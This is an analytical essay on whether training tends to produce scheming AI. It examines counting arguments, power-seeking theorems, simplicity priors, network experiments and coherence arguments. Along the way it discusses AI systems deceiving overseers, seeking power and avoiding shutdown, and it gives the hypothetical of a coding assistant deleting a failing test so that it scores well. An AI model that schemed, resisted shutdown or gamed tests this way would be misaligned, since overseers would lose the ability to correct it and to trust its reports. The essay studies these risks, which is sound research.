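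He also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and there is no other evidence, 1 in 1,000 seems a sensible probability for each person, even though the murderer wasn't chosen by lottery. But goals, unlike people, have no obvious units to count. Wanting paperclips could be one goal or a million, depending on whether each size and colour of paperclip counts separately. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote to his report that the space of goals strictly needs a measure, a rule for how much each part of it counts, and nobody has supplied one.

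### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper that introduced the modern idea of scheming, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted programs. Many different programs can compute the same function, and so can many different settings of a network's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Simple functions have far more programs than complicated ones do, so he argued that overfitting no longer looks likely if we count programs.

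An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose every program is 100 bits (0s or 1s) long, and a general rule for addition takes up 20 of them. The other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs contain the rule. Suppose memorising takes 90 bits, 30 to store the training answers and 60 to store arbitrary answers to everything else. Only the 30 have to match the training data, so the remaining 70 can be anything, and 2^70 programs memorise. There are 2^60 memorised functions and only one general rule, but 1,024 times as many programs compute the rule as compute all the memorised functions combined.

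This avoids the false prediction about overfitting, but it doesn't show that schemers outnumber non-schemers. Critics replied that "more parameter settings produce schemers" is a factual claim about networks that could easily be false. Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking are discussed below, said that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to do the count, and that Hubinger agrees. Hubinger also concedes that it is hard to draw conclusions about something like deception from facts about parameters. Counting programs is also partly an appeal to simplicity, because it favours functions with short programs.

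Experiments can show which goals training produces in small cases. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points to a 2023 study by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the system learned the intended goal, even though astronomically many strange goals also fitted the new data. Another commenter objects that a capable schemer would give the right answers however developers varied the training, so no such change could rule out its goal, but grants that scheming of this kind was far beyond the system in the coin game.

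### Genomes for legs

The argument resumed in a forum exchange in mid-2026. One participant compared counting possible goals to judging the size of countries from a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. AI systems are complicated, the participant argued, and describing them by their goals alone can distort the proportions just as badly. Another participant replied that the choice of description hardly matters, because friendly minds take up a tiny part of almost any space of possibilities. If every parameter of an enormous network were set at random, this participant argued, a few settings would make it superintelligent, and only a minute fraction of those would also make it friendly.

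The first participant answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible genomes that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain or some other thinking tissue. But it turned out not to be very hard for evolution to produce clever animals with legs, because evolution doesn't pick genomes at random.

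So a feature can be extremely rare among the possibilities but common among the results. This doesn't mean friendliness will be common too. Evolution favoured legs because of what animals could do with them, whereas training favours whatever earns reward, and a schemer that imitates friendliness might earn as much as an AI that is friendly.

The two participants ended up closer than they began. The one who defended counting made up figures to illustrate the chance that a superintelligent network would be friendly: less than one in a billion billion for a random network, about 20% for one built on a model that had already been through ordinary pretraining, and perhaps 50% after further training. Both agreed that counting provides some evidence. But an estimate that can move from almost zero to 50% in this way depends almost entirely on beliefs about training.

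### What the power-seeking theorems count

The usual case for expecting catastrophe includes the claim that advanced AI will seek power whatever its final goal, and this claim has a similar problem. Thorstad notes in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that several researchers have tried to prove something like this mathematically.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the best-known proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on where it is. An optimal policy is the rule for choosing moves that earns the most reward. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

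A small case shows where "most" comes from. Suppose an agent can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, where it can choose any of three other states and stay there. The four final states have four different rewards, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the best policy is to go right and avoid shutdown.

The theorem uses the same kind of count. For any reward function, at least half of the ways to shuffle its rewards among the states favour keeping options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise this share to at least three-quarters for a simple environment. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

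The mathematics is correct, but a prediction about real systems needs two more assumptions. The first is that developers end up with a reward function as if they had shuffled the rewards at random, when they actually choose rewards to get particular behaviour. The second is that the states are described in the right way. If going left let the agent choose between nine different ways of shutting down, each a separate state, shutting down would be best in 9 cases out of 12. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explicitly appeals to indifference. It models an agent with "randomly generated" goals, drawn from a distribution that is symmetric between outcomes, to represent ignorance about what the agent wants.

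Turner has since criticized this use of his work. In 2024 he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them, and said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. In the methods that developers use, he says, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, which doesn't imply that the network will try to get as much reward as possible. We may therefore learn little about trained networks from a theorem about policies that do get as much reward as possible.

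Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, shows how much depends on the distribution. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires come from a random draw over all possible desires. A "world" is a complete way things could turn out, and the draw meets three conditions:

- on average, Sia's desires are equally well satisfied in every world
- for each world, they are as likely to be above that average by any given amount as below it
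- knowing how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others

Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If she has three options that lead to different worlds, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, even if one of them is to seize power.

Gallow does find some biases. When Sia has more than two options and the draw follows a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are more certain. She also tends to keep her current desires and to choose acts that leave her more choices later, which partly agrees with Turner's theorem. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws the lesson that arguments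 about power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about what artificial agents are like and what they want.

The two results differ partly because Gallow lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, she may not want to stop to turn humanity's atoms into computers, even if doing so would give her more digits later. According to Gallow, Turner and colleagues use a description of the world that leaves such preferences out.

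Gallow's distribution is no more realistic than theirs. Under the third condition, knowing that Sia loves a world with 1,000 paperclips doesn't help us predict how she feels about one with 1,001. Real goals have patterns, and so would the goals of a system that had learned from human text or from rewards for particular tasks. Gallow accepts the random draw only for the sake of argument. His paper is a good reply to people who say that random goals are enough to make catastrophe likely, but it isn't evidence that the systems people build won't seek power.

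### A count that reassures

Other people use counting to argue that dangerous systems are unlikely. In a blog post about their research on how AI systems fail, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) write that we shouldn't expect AI systems to act as coherent optimisers "without considerable effort". A coherent optimiser is a system that consistently pursues one objective. Their paper, *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), goes further. It treats language models as dynamical systems, which move from one state to the next by some rule, and points out that optimisers of a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A set has measure zero when it takes up none of the space around it, as a line takes up none of the area of a square. If we picked a dynamical system at random, the chance of getting an optimiser would be zero.

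*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, includes a rebuttal by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Claude argued that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, so by the same reasoning nobody should expect language models to write coherent text, which they do. Developers don't pick systems at random, but train them to be useful.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that the rebuttal is correct and "is the point". He argues that almost every interesting property of a dynamical system has measure zero, so developers have to work hard to get any of them. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument much less reassuring, because developers are already working hard to build systems that can carry out long and difficult tasks. He answers that they are trying to reduce errors of every kind, so we don't yet know whether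 the remaining errors will be consistent or erratic. That is a question for experiments, and the measure-zero claim doesn't help to answer it.

The two counts also contradict each other, since the same method puts the probability of scheming near 100% or at zero, depending on the space. Almost all goals compatible with good training scores belong to schemers. But a schemer that consistently pursues one goal is an optimiser, and optimisers make up a zero fraction of the space of dynamical systems. The second count therefore also gives zero probability to an optimiser with exactly the goal its developers intended.

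### Trying another description

You can check a counting argument by describing the possibilities in a different way and seeing whether the probability changes. If it does, the original probability came from how the possibilities were described.

Suppose someone describes an AI system by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it tells the truth to its users and whether it lets people switch it off. Only the combination with all twenty right is acceptable. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, so treating all combinations as equally likely gives the acceptable one a probability of about one in a million.

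Now suppose that training gets each feature right 90% of the time and that its mistakes are independent. The probability that all twenty are right is 0.9^20, or 12%. If training gets each one right 99% of the time, the probability is 82%. The table also gives the probability of an acceptable result if people could tolerate one or two wrong features, the kind of tolerance Grace asks about.

| How each feature is settled | All 20 right | At least 18 right |
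|---|---|---|
| By coin toss, as uniform counting assumes | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Training gets it right 90% of the time | 12% | 68% |
| Training gets it right 99% of the time | 82% | 99.9% |

We can redescribe the system by splitting each feature into ten finer ones, so that "tells the truth" becomes telling the truth about medicine, about money and so on. With 200 features, uniform counting gives one chance in about 10^60 instead of one in a million, although the system hasn't changed. But if developers had found that training gets each of the original twenty features completely right 99% of the time, the answer would still be 82%, however finely the features were described.

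The 82% depends on training being equally reliable for every feature. Suppose one of the twenty is "doesn't deceive its overseers", and training gets it right only 10% of the time because successful deception earns just as much reward as honesty. Even if training gets each of the other nineteen right 99% of the time, the chance that all twenty are right falls to 8%. People who disagree about scheming mostly disagree about that one feature, and counting the million combinations doesn't show how likely training is to get it right.

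## Checking an appeal to simplicity

People often defend a claim about an AI system as the simplest explanation of its behaviour. Someone worried about AI may say that "it wants power" explains a lot of behaviour in three words, while someone who isn't worried may say that a language model only predicts text, so we needn't suppose it wants anything. Both rely on parsimony, or Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Animal psychologists have a similar rule, Morgan's canon, against crediting an animal with a higher mental ability when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Checking such an argument means asking how the person measures simplicity, and why an explanation that is simpler on that measure should be more likely to be true.

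### Simplicity in bits

The most precise measure of simplicity is description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. No program can work out the complexity of every string, so researchers estimate it with compression methods like those that make zip files.

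A simplicity prior turns these lengths into starting probabilities. A hypothesis whose shortest program is L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, the odds in its favour are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. Someone who started with those odds would need five independent pieces of evidence, each favouring the longer hypothesis by 5 to 1, before thinking it more likely.

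Ten bits is hardly more than one typed character, and the lengths depend on the programming language. Suppose language A has a short built-in command for "an agent pursuing a goal", while language B has one for "a habit that reward has strengthened". The lengths below are invented.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| "The system wants power" | 100 bits | 115 bits |
| "The system repeats what its training rewarded" | 110 bits | 105 bits |
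| Odds from the simplicity prior | 1,024 to 1 for wanting power | 1,024 to 1 for repeating |

Changing the language has shifted the comparison by 20 bits and reversed the odds, although the evidence is the same.

The usual answer is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if it has a translator, so a string's complexities in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator. For a very long string, this difference is negligible compared with the total. But a translator between two real programming languages takes up far more than 20 bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the comparison in the table would hold in another language. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that the gap between two languages for a particular string can be as large as you like. Carlsmith calls the view that all such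 measures track one objective kind of simplicity "simplicity realism". His impression is that different measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume that the view is true.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published the best-known attempt to justify a simplicity prior. His method predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, giving a probability for each bit before it appears. It assigns a starting weight to every prediction rule that a computer could follow and predicts with the weighted average of them all. After each bit appears, it uses Bayes' rule to update the weights, multiplying each one by the probability that rule gave to the bit and then rescaling them all. In the version that people connect with Occam's razor, a rule of length L starts with a weight of 2^−L.

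To see how well the mixture does, score each prediction by its loss, −log2 *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the bit that appeared. A prediction made with certainty loses nothing if it is right, a 50% prediction loses one bit, and a 25% prediction loses two. The mixture's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of some rule in the pool, and it obeys a simple limit:

regret against rule *i* ≤ −log2 *w*(*i*)

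Here *w*(*i*) is the rule's starting weight. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence is a sum over all the rules, and rule *i* contributes *w*(*i*) times the probability it gives the sequence. The sum can't be lower than that one contribution, and taking logarithms gives the limit. So if the best rule is 100 bits long, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than that rule does, however long the sequence gets. Over a million predictions, this is an average of at most 0.0001 bits each.

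Some of the method's supporters say it may solve the problem of induction, the question of what justifies using the past to predict the future. If they are right, there is a mathematical reason to prefer simple hypotheses.

### What the theorem doesn't prove

Sterkenburg argues that the guarantee comes from including all the rules, and that favouring the short ones adds nothing to it. The limit on regret holds for any weights, as long as every rule gets some. If someone swapped the weights of a 10-bit rule and a 1,000-bit rule, the mixture would learn the first more slowly and the second faster, but it would still learn every pattern in the pool. Some tilt towards short programs is also unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all be equally probable if the total is to be 1, and any prior has to give very little to nearly all of the very long ones. Carlsmith notes in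 passing that this makes "shorter programs get more probability" much less informative than it sounds.

The predictor is also impossible to build. Hilary Putnam found the reason in 1963, while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction. For any prediction program, a second program can generate a sequence that the first predicts badly. Before each bit, the second program runs the first to compute its probability of a 1, then outputs a 0 if that probability is more than 50% and a 1 otherwise. The predictor never gives more than 50% to the bit that appears, so after 1,000 bits it has lost at least 1,000 bits, while a copy of the generating program would have lost none. Every prediction program therefore fails on some pattern that a computer can produce, and since Solomonoff's mixture succeeds on all such patterns, it can't be a program.

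Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous around 1970 by enlarging the pool to include rules that a computer can only approximate. The mixture then belongs to its own pool, which seems to avoid Putnam's argument. But a computer still can't calculate the mixture's predictions. It can produce estimates that converge on the right probability, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is.

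Sterkenburg reports several replies from defenders. Solomonoff proposed that the ideal could be a "gold standard" for practical methods, which approximate it by limiting how long each program may run. Sterkenburg objects that any prediction method counts as an approximation for some choice of programming language, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules nothing out. Defenders also say that the choice of language eventually stops mattering, because predictors built on different languages converge as data accumulate. Sven Neth pointed out in 2023 that these two defences conflict, since the approximations a computer can run needn't converge. A defender could still argue that one language is the most natural. Sterkenburg allows for this, but thinks it amounts to arguing for a particular set of assumptions about the world, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

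He seems to be right about what the theorem proves. A simplicity prior can still be a sensible assumption where it has a good record, as in physics, but it has no record for hypotheses about the goals of advanced AI systems.

### Are schemers simpler?

Simplicity enters the debate about scheming in a different way. Here the question is whether training itself prefers simple algorithms, and whether a schemer's algorithm is simpler than an honest system's. Carlsmith complains that people who discuss this are often vague about what they mean by "simple", and he separates several meanings:

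- *Re-writing simplicity* is the length of the program that someone would need to rewrite the network's algorithm in an ordinary language such as Python.
- *Parameter simplicity* is about how many of its parameters the network uses to carry out the algorithm, with fewer being simpler.
- *Trivial simplicity* is just a high starting probability under another name. If half the 1,000 suspects in a town are men, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog".

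Trivial simplicity, where "simpler" just means "more likely", makes Occam's razor true by definition and can lead to double counting. Someone who already thinks schemers are likely because of the counting argument can't cite their "simplicity" in this sense as a further reason.

Carlsmith finds parameter simplicity the most useful of the three, because there is a clear reason for training to favour it. A network that needs fewer parameters for one job has more left over for other jobs that earn reward.

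Like the counting argument, the simplicity argument for expecting schemers starts from the claim that many different goals would lead a system to scheme. Training can select a very simple one, whereas a goal such as following instructions honestly may be complicated. Hubinger has worked through a simplified version in which all systems have the same world model and planning procedure and differ only in the length of their goals.

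Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal than honesty. Suppose that at most 1% of a trillion-parameter network represents concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. Each then takes up at most a million parameters, so replacing honesty with the simplest imaginable goal would save about a millionth of the network. Even that estimate is too high, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway in order to fake it. The saving depends only on how many parameters it takes to turn a concept the network already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but once you understand both, it isn't obvious that pursuing it takes more brainpower. If a network had 2^50 concepts, it could label each one with 50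 bits, so at one parameter per bit a schemer might save about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

How much that advantage matters depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other work, saving 50 of them makes almost no difference. But if training produced each possible system with probability 2^−L, as a simplicity prior would, a 50-bit advantage would mean odds of about 10^15 to 1 in favour of the schemer. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to imagine something like this, where training produces systems in proportion to their simplicity, but Carlsmith doesn't take it for granted himself.

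The same assumption can count against schemers, though. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith suggests this could take extra parameters. If it took 51 bits more than an honest system needs, the schemer would lose its whole advantage, but nobody knows the size of the advantage or of this extra requirement to within 50 bits.

A very strong preference for simplicity would also have odd results. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should produce systems that try to maximise hydrogen, even if developers had only rewarded them for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and most stories about schemers give them goals that have some connection with their training. Prominence in training might make a goal simpler for the network to pursue, but that would also favour the alternatives to scheming,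 because reward and the goal that developers intend are prominent in training too.

In a footnote, he also gives a reason why a preference for simple functions might not extend to goals. If the patterns in the world tend to be simple, a learning method that is biased toward simple patterns will get more answers right. A goal doesn't describe anything, so a simpler goal is no more accurate than a complicated one.

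Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small. Whether simplicity supports a high probability of scheming therefore depends almost entirely on how strongly training favors simpler goals.

### What small networks prefer

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) measured this preference in small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers.

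The probability of getting a particular function of complexity K fell roughly as 2^−K, which is the form of a simplicity prior. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The two effects nearly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute something simple as something complicated. Counting functions wrongly predicts that networks will fail to learn addition because the count includes the growing number of complicated functions but not the lower probability of each one.

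Mingard and colleagues then tested whether weakening the preference for simplicity hurt learning. They did this in one type of network by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, which makes complicated functions more common. They trained the original and weakened versions on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, the weakened version made far more mistakes. When it was very complicated, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. Even the weakened network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, so a learner can have a very strong preference for simplicity and still overfit.

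The team also found that accuracy fell as the preference weakened in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. These networks were too big for them to calculate the probabilities directly. They also couldn't make the preference much stronger than it normally is, so they have tested only the effect of weakening it. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting, but objects to the suggestion that it may be connected with Solomonoff's universal prior. He says they found one particular bias that resembles one particular compression method and happens to suit their data. The next step is to find out which data it suits.

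Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide part of the answer in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They varied the activation function, a small formula that each unit in a network applies to its input. Earlier research had traced much of the preference for simplicity to the most common one, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The team used a computer to search for better formulas for more than 20 datasets. The search repeatedly trained a network with a fixed formula, then adjusted the formula to improve accuracy on data held back from training.

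The search gained almost nothing over ReLU in image classification, and when it started from ReLU it ended near a smoothed version that is already widely used. It helped much more when the same networks had to give a digit's value as a number instead of choosing one of ten labels. On that task, accuracy rose with the complexity of the function the network had learned. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits the data with a series of questions. The new formulas closed this gap. In tabular data, a small change such as a different day of the week can alter the right answer abruptly, and a network biased toward smooth, simple functions is slow to learn this. Simple functions still did best on some of the datasets.

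These results suggest that neural networks don't all share a single simplicity bias. Its strength depends on design choices, and it helps on some tasks but not others. It can also do harm by encouraging shortcuts, in which a network relies on an easy feature that happens to accompany the correct answer in training. The system that learned to move right in the coin game may be an example, since moving right is arguably a simpler rule than finding the coin. A preference for simplicity could therefore give a system the wrong goal without making it a schemer.

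Language models are much harder to measure. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly picked parameters would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small language model. They moved the trained network's parameters in many random directions, measured how far they could go before its predictions changed noticeably, and used these distances to estimate the volume of the region where the predictions stay nearly the same. The chance was about one in 10^360,000,000, roughly that of correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

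Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image network with 3.4 million parameters, once normally and once with an added "poison" term that rewarded it for doing badly on images outside the training set. Both versions learned the training images, but the poisoned one ended up in a smaller region, which makes it more complex on this measure. That agrees with Mingard and colleagues. Scherlis and Belrose hope such measurements might one day help detect scheming, but the method is nowhere near precise enough yet. Their figure for Pythia corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, and a schemer's supposed advantage of 50 bits would be one part in 24 million of that. They also say they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

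### Do good solutions take up more room?

Many parameter settings fit a network's training data perfectly, but only some of them do well on new data. According to the volume hypothesis, proposed by Chiang and colleagues in 2022, training finds the good settings because they take up more of the parameter space. The other main explanation is that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps, favours good settings even if they are rare. This matters for Hubinger's argument that we should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions, because the count is a fair guide to what training will produce only if training finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume.

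Chiang and colleagues tested the idea by "guess and check". They repeatedly picked all the parameters at random until they had a network that fitted the training data, and found that such networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that the starting parameters used in this comparison had made gradient descent stop too early. They made 2,000 networks by each method to tell handwritten 0s from 7s, using 16 training images. With the original starting parameters, the trained networks got 83.6% of new images right and the guessed ones 82.8%. With standard starting parameters, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the guessed ones stayed about the same.

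Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly, and it improved nearly all of them. Extra width helped trained networks but not guessed ones, whereas extra layers tended to hurt both. They infer that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent and the harm of depth comes from the network's design. Their training sets had at most 32 images, because the chance of guessing a network that fits falls rapidly as images are added.

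Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used a physics technique for simulating how molecules move to estimate how many parameter settings give each level of performance. Across four tasks, typical settings that fitted the training data did at least as well on new data as the ones gradient descent found.

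Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile the two results in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* by proposing that the answer depends on the amount of training data. They studied networks with about 76,000 or 152,000 parameters, where each parameter was either +1 or −1. Guessing would have taken far too long, so they used a random walk that flips a few parameters at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is. The walk avoids combinations it has estimated to be common. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimate is accurate. Their longest run took 645 hours.

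The table gives the percentage of new images that their basic network classified correctly. "Typical" means the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training data.

| Training images | Digits: typical | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

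Across three network designs and both sets of images, gradient descent led by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 training images and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is the main factor when data are scarce, and that network design matters more as data increase.

However, gradient descent always stayed ahead, and in a few cases its lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 images. Its lead on digits also grew if we measure it by the ratio of mistakes. With 30 images, the typical network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the trained one, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

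Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to Yang and colleagues having used more data than Peleg and Hein. But their own measurements stop at 600 images, so they haven't shown that typical settings catch up when there is more data. Network width and the restriction to +1 and −1 may also account for some of the disagreement. In one task that Yang and colleagues studied, the advantage of typical settings disappeared once the network was wide enough.

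A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), found that the two kinds of network can react very differently to further training, even after learning a task equally well. The task was modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. When the researchers made the networks memorise some new, noisy data, the ones sampled from typical settings still got about 95% of the original problems right, while the ones trained by a common form of gradient descent dropped to about 75%.

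None of these networks has a goal in the sense that the argument about scheming requires. They classify small pictures or compute simple functions, and the researchers know the right answers. The experiments show that the solutions training tends to produce vary with the design, the task and perhaps the amount of data, but they don't show whether honesty is a simpler goal than power for a large model. The closest comparison to a schemer is the poisoned network, which also does well in training and badly elsewhere. But a poisoned network presumably has to encode many separate wrong answers, which takes a lot of bits, while a schemer's bad behaviour could all follow from one short rule.

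### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour would not reveal its goals, even if we could settle on a measure of simplicity and observe everything the system does.

They describe an agent by a reward function, R, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation of the agent is a pair, (p, R), that produces the observed behaviour. Take a man who sets his alarm for six every day and then stays in bed until eight. All of these pairs fit everything he does:

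| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To get up early | Plans sensibly at night, but gives in to sleepiness in the morning |
| Nothing | Does what he does regardless of what he wants |
| To do exactly what he does at every moment | Always takes the best action |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does | Always takes the worst action |
| Not to get up early | Acts just as the man in the first row would, by reversing his own goal and then planning for the reversed one |

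Most people would choose the first row. But watching him for longer can't show whether that choice is right, because the pairs imply the same behavior in every possible situation.

A simplicity prior doesn't help either. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so a description of any pair that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows need hardly anything beyond that description. "Do what he does regardless", for example, is the behaviour plus a few symbols. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available. The last row is the first with its goal and planner both reversed, so it is at most a few symbols longer. If the reversal adds 5 bits, a simplicity prior favours the first row over the last by only 32 to 1, and no observation of the man's behaviour will change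 those odds.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a reward function are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the sensible pair is just "0" and all the others are extremely long, but only someone who already knew the right answer could do so. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how large each human bias is in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so behaviour alone doesn't determine these details.

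People still regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Their paper is about learning human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. It may have wanted a high score and found an efficient way to get one, or it may have wanted to help and misjudged what would be helpful. The first explanation sounds simpler only to someone who already assumes that the system rarely makes mistakes.

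Unlike with people, developers of an AI system know what its training rewarded, can rerun the training with changes, and can examine the network's internals. The proof applies to an observer who sees only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out learning a system's goals in these ways. But it does mean that "the simplest reading is that it wants power" needs a further premise about how competent the system is. The more competent someone assumes it is, the more its harmful actions will look intended.

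## Checking the assumption of one agent with one goal

People who expect an AI system to be highly competent often also expect it to behave like one agent with one fixed goal. Many rely on an argument that any sufficiently capable agent must be, in effect, an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent has a single utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent doesn't need to calculate expected utilities, as long as it chooses the actions that maximise them.

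The argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent's choices don't maximise expected utility, someone can exploit it with a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. Advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore act as expected utility maximisers.

People usually add that such a system will gather resources and resist shutdown. Others skip the argument and start from its conclusion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, for example, assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and calls this the standard assumption in AI safety research about how a rational agent chooses means to its ends.

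### Three fruits and a small fee

The usual example of exploitation is a money pump, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates with fruit. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. Starting with an apple, it pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has an apple again but three cents less, and it will repeat the same trades.

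These preferences break one of four conditions, or axioms, that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s:

- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes apples at least as much as pears, and pears at least as much as quinces, it likes apples at least as much as quinces.
- *Independence.* If it prefers an apple to a pear, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple to a coin toss for a pear, as long as losing the toss brings the same result in both cases.
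- *Continuity.* If it likes apples best and quinces least, it will give up a pear for a gamble between an apple and a quince when the chance of the apple is high enough, and keep the pear when that chance is low enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Their theorem is not about exploitation, so supporting the argument's first premise requires a money pump, or something similar, for each way of violating an axiom.

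### Looking for the theorem

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that no theorem establishes the first premise, although AI safety researchers had cited such theorems for about fifteen years. He checked what each of the cited results proves. In the table, a choice is "dominated" if some alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none.

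| Result | What it proves | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms act as if maximising expected utility | A link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences, as opposed to beliefs |
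| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Any limit on preferences, and any mention of losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to expect completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

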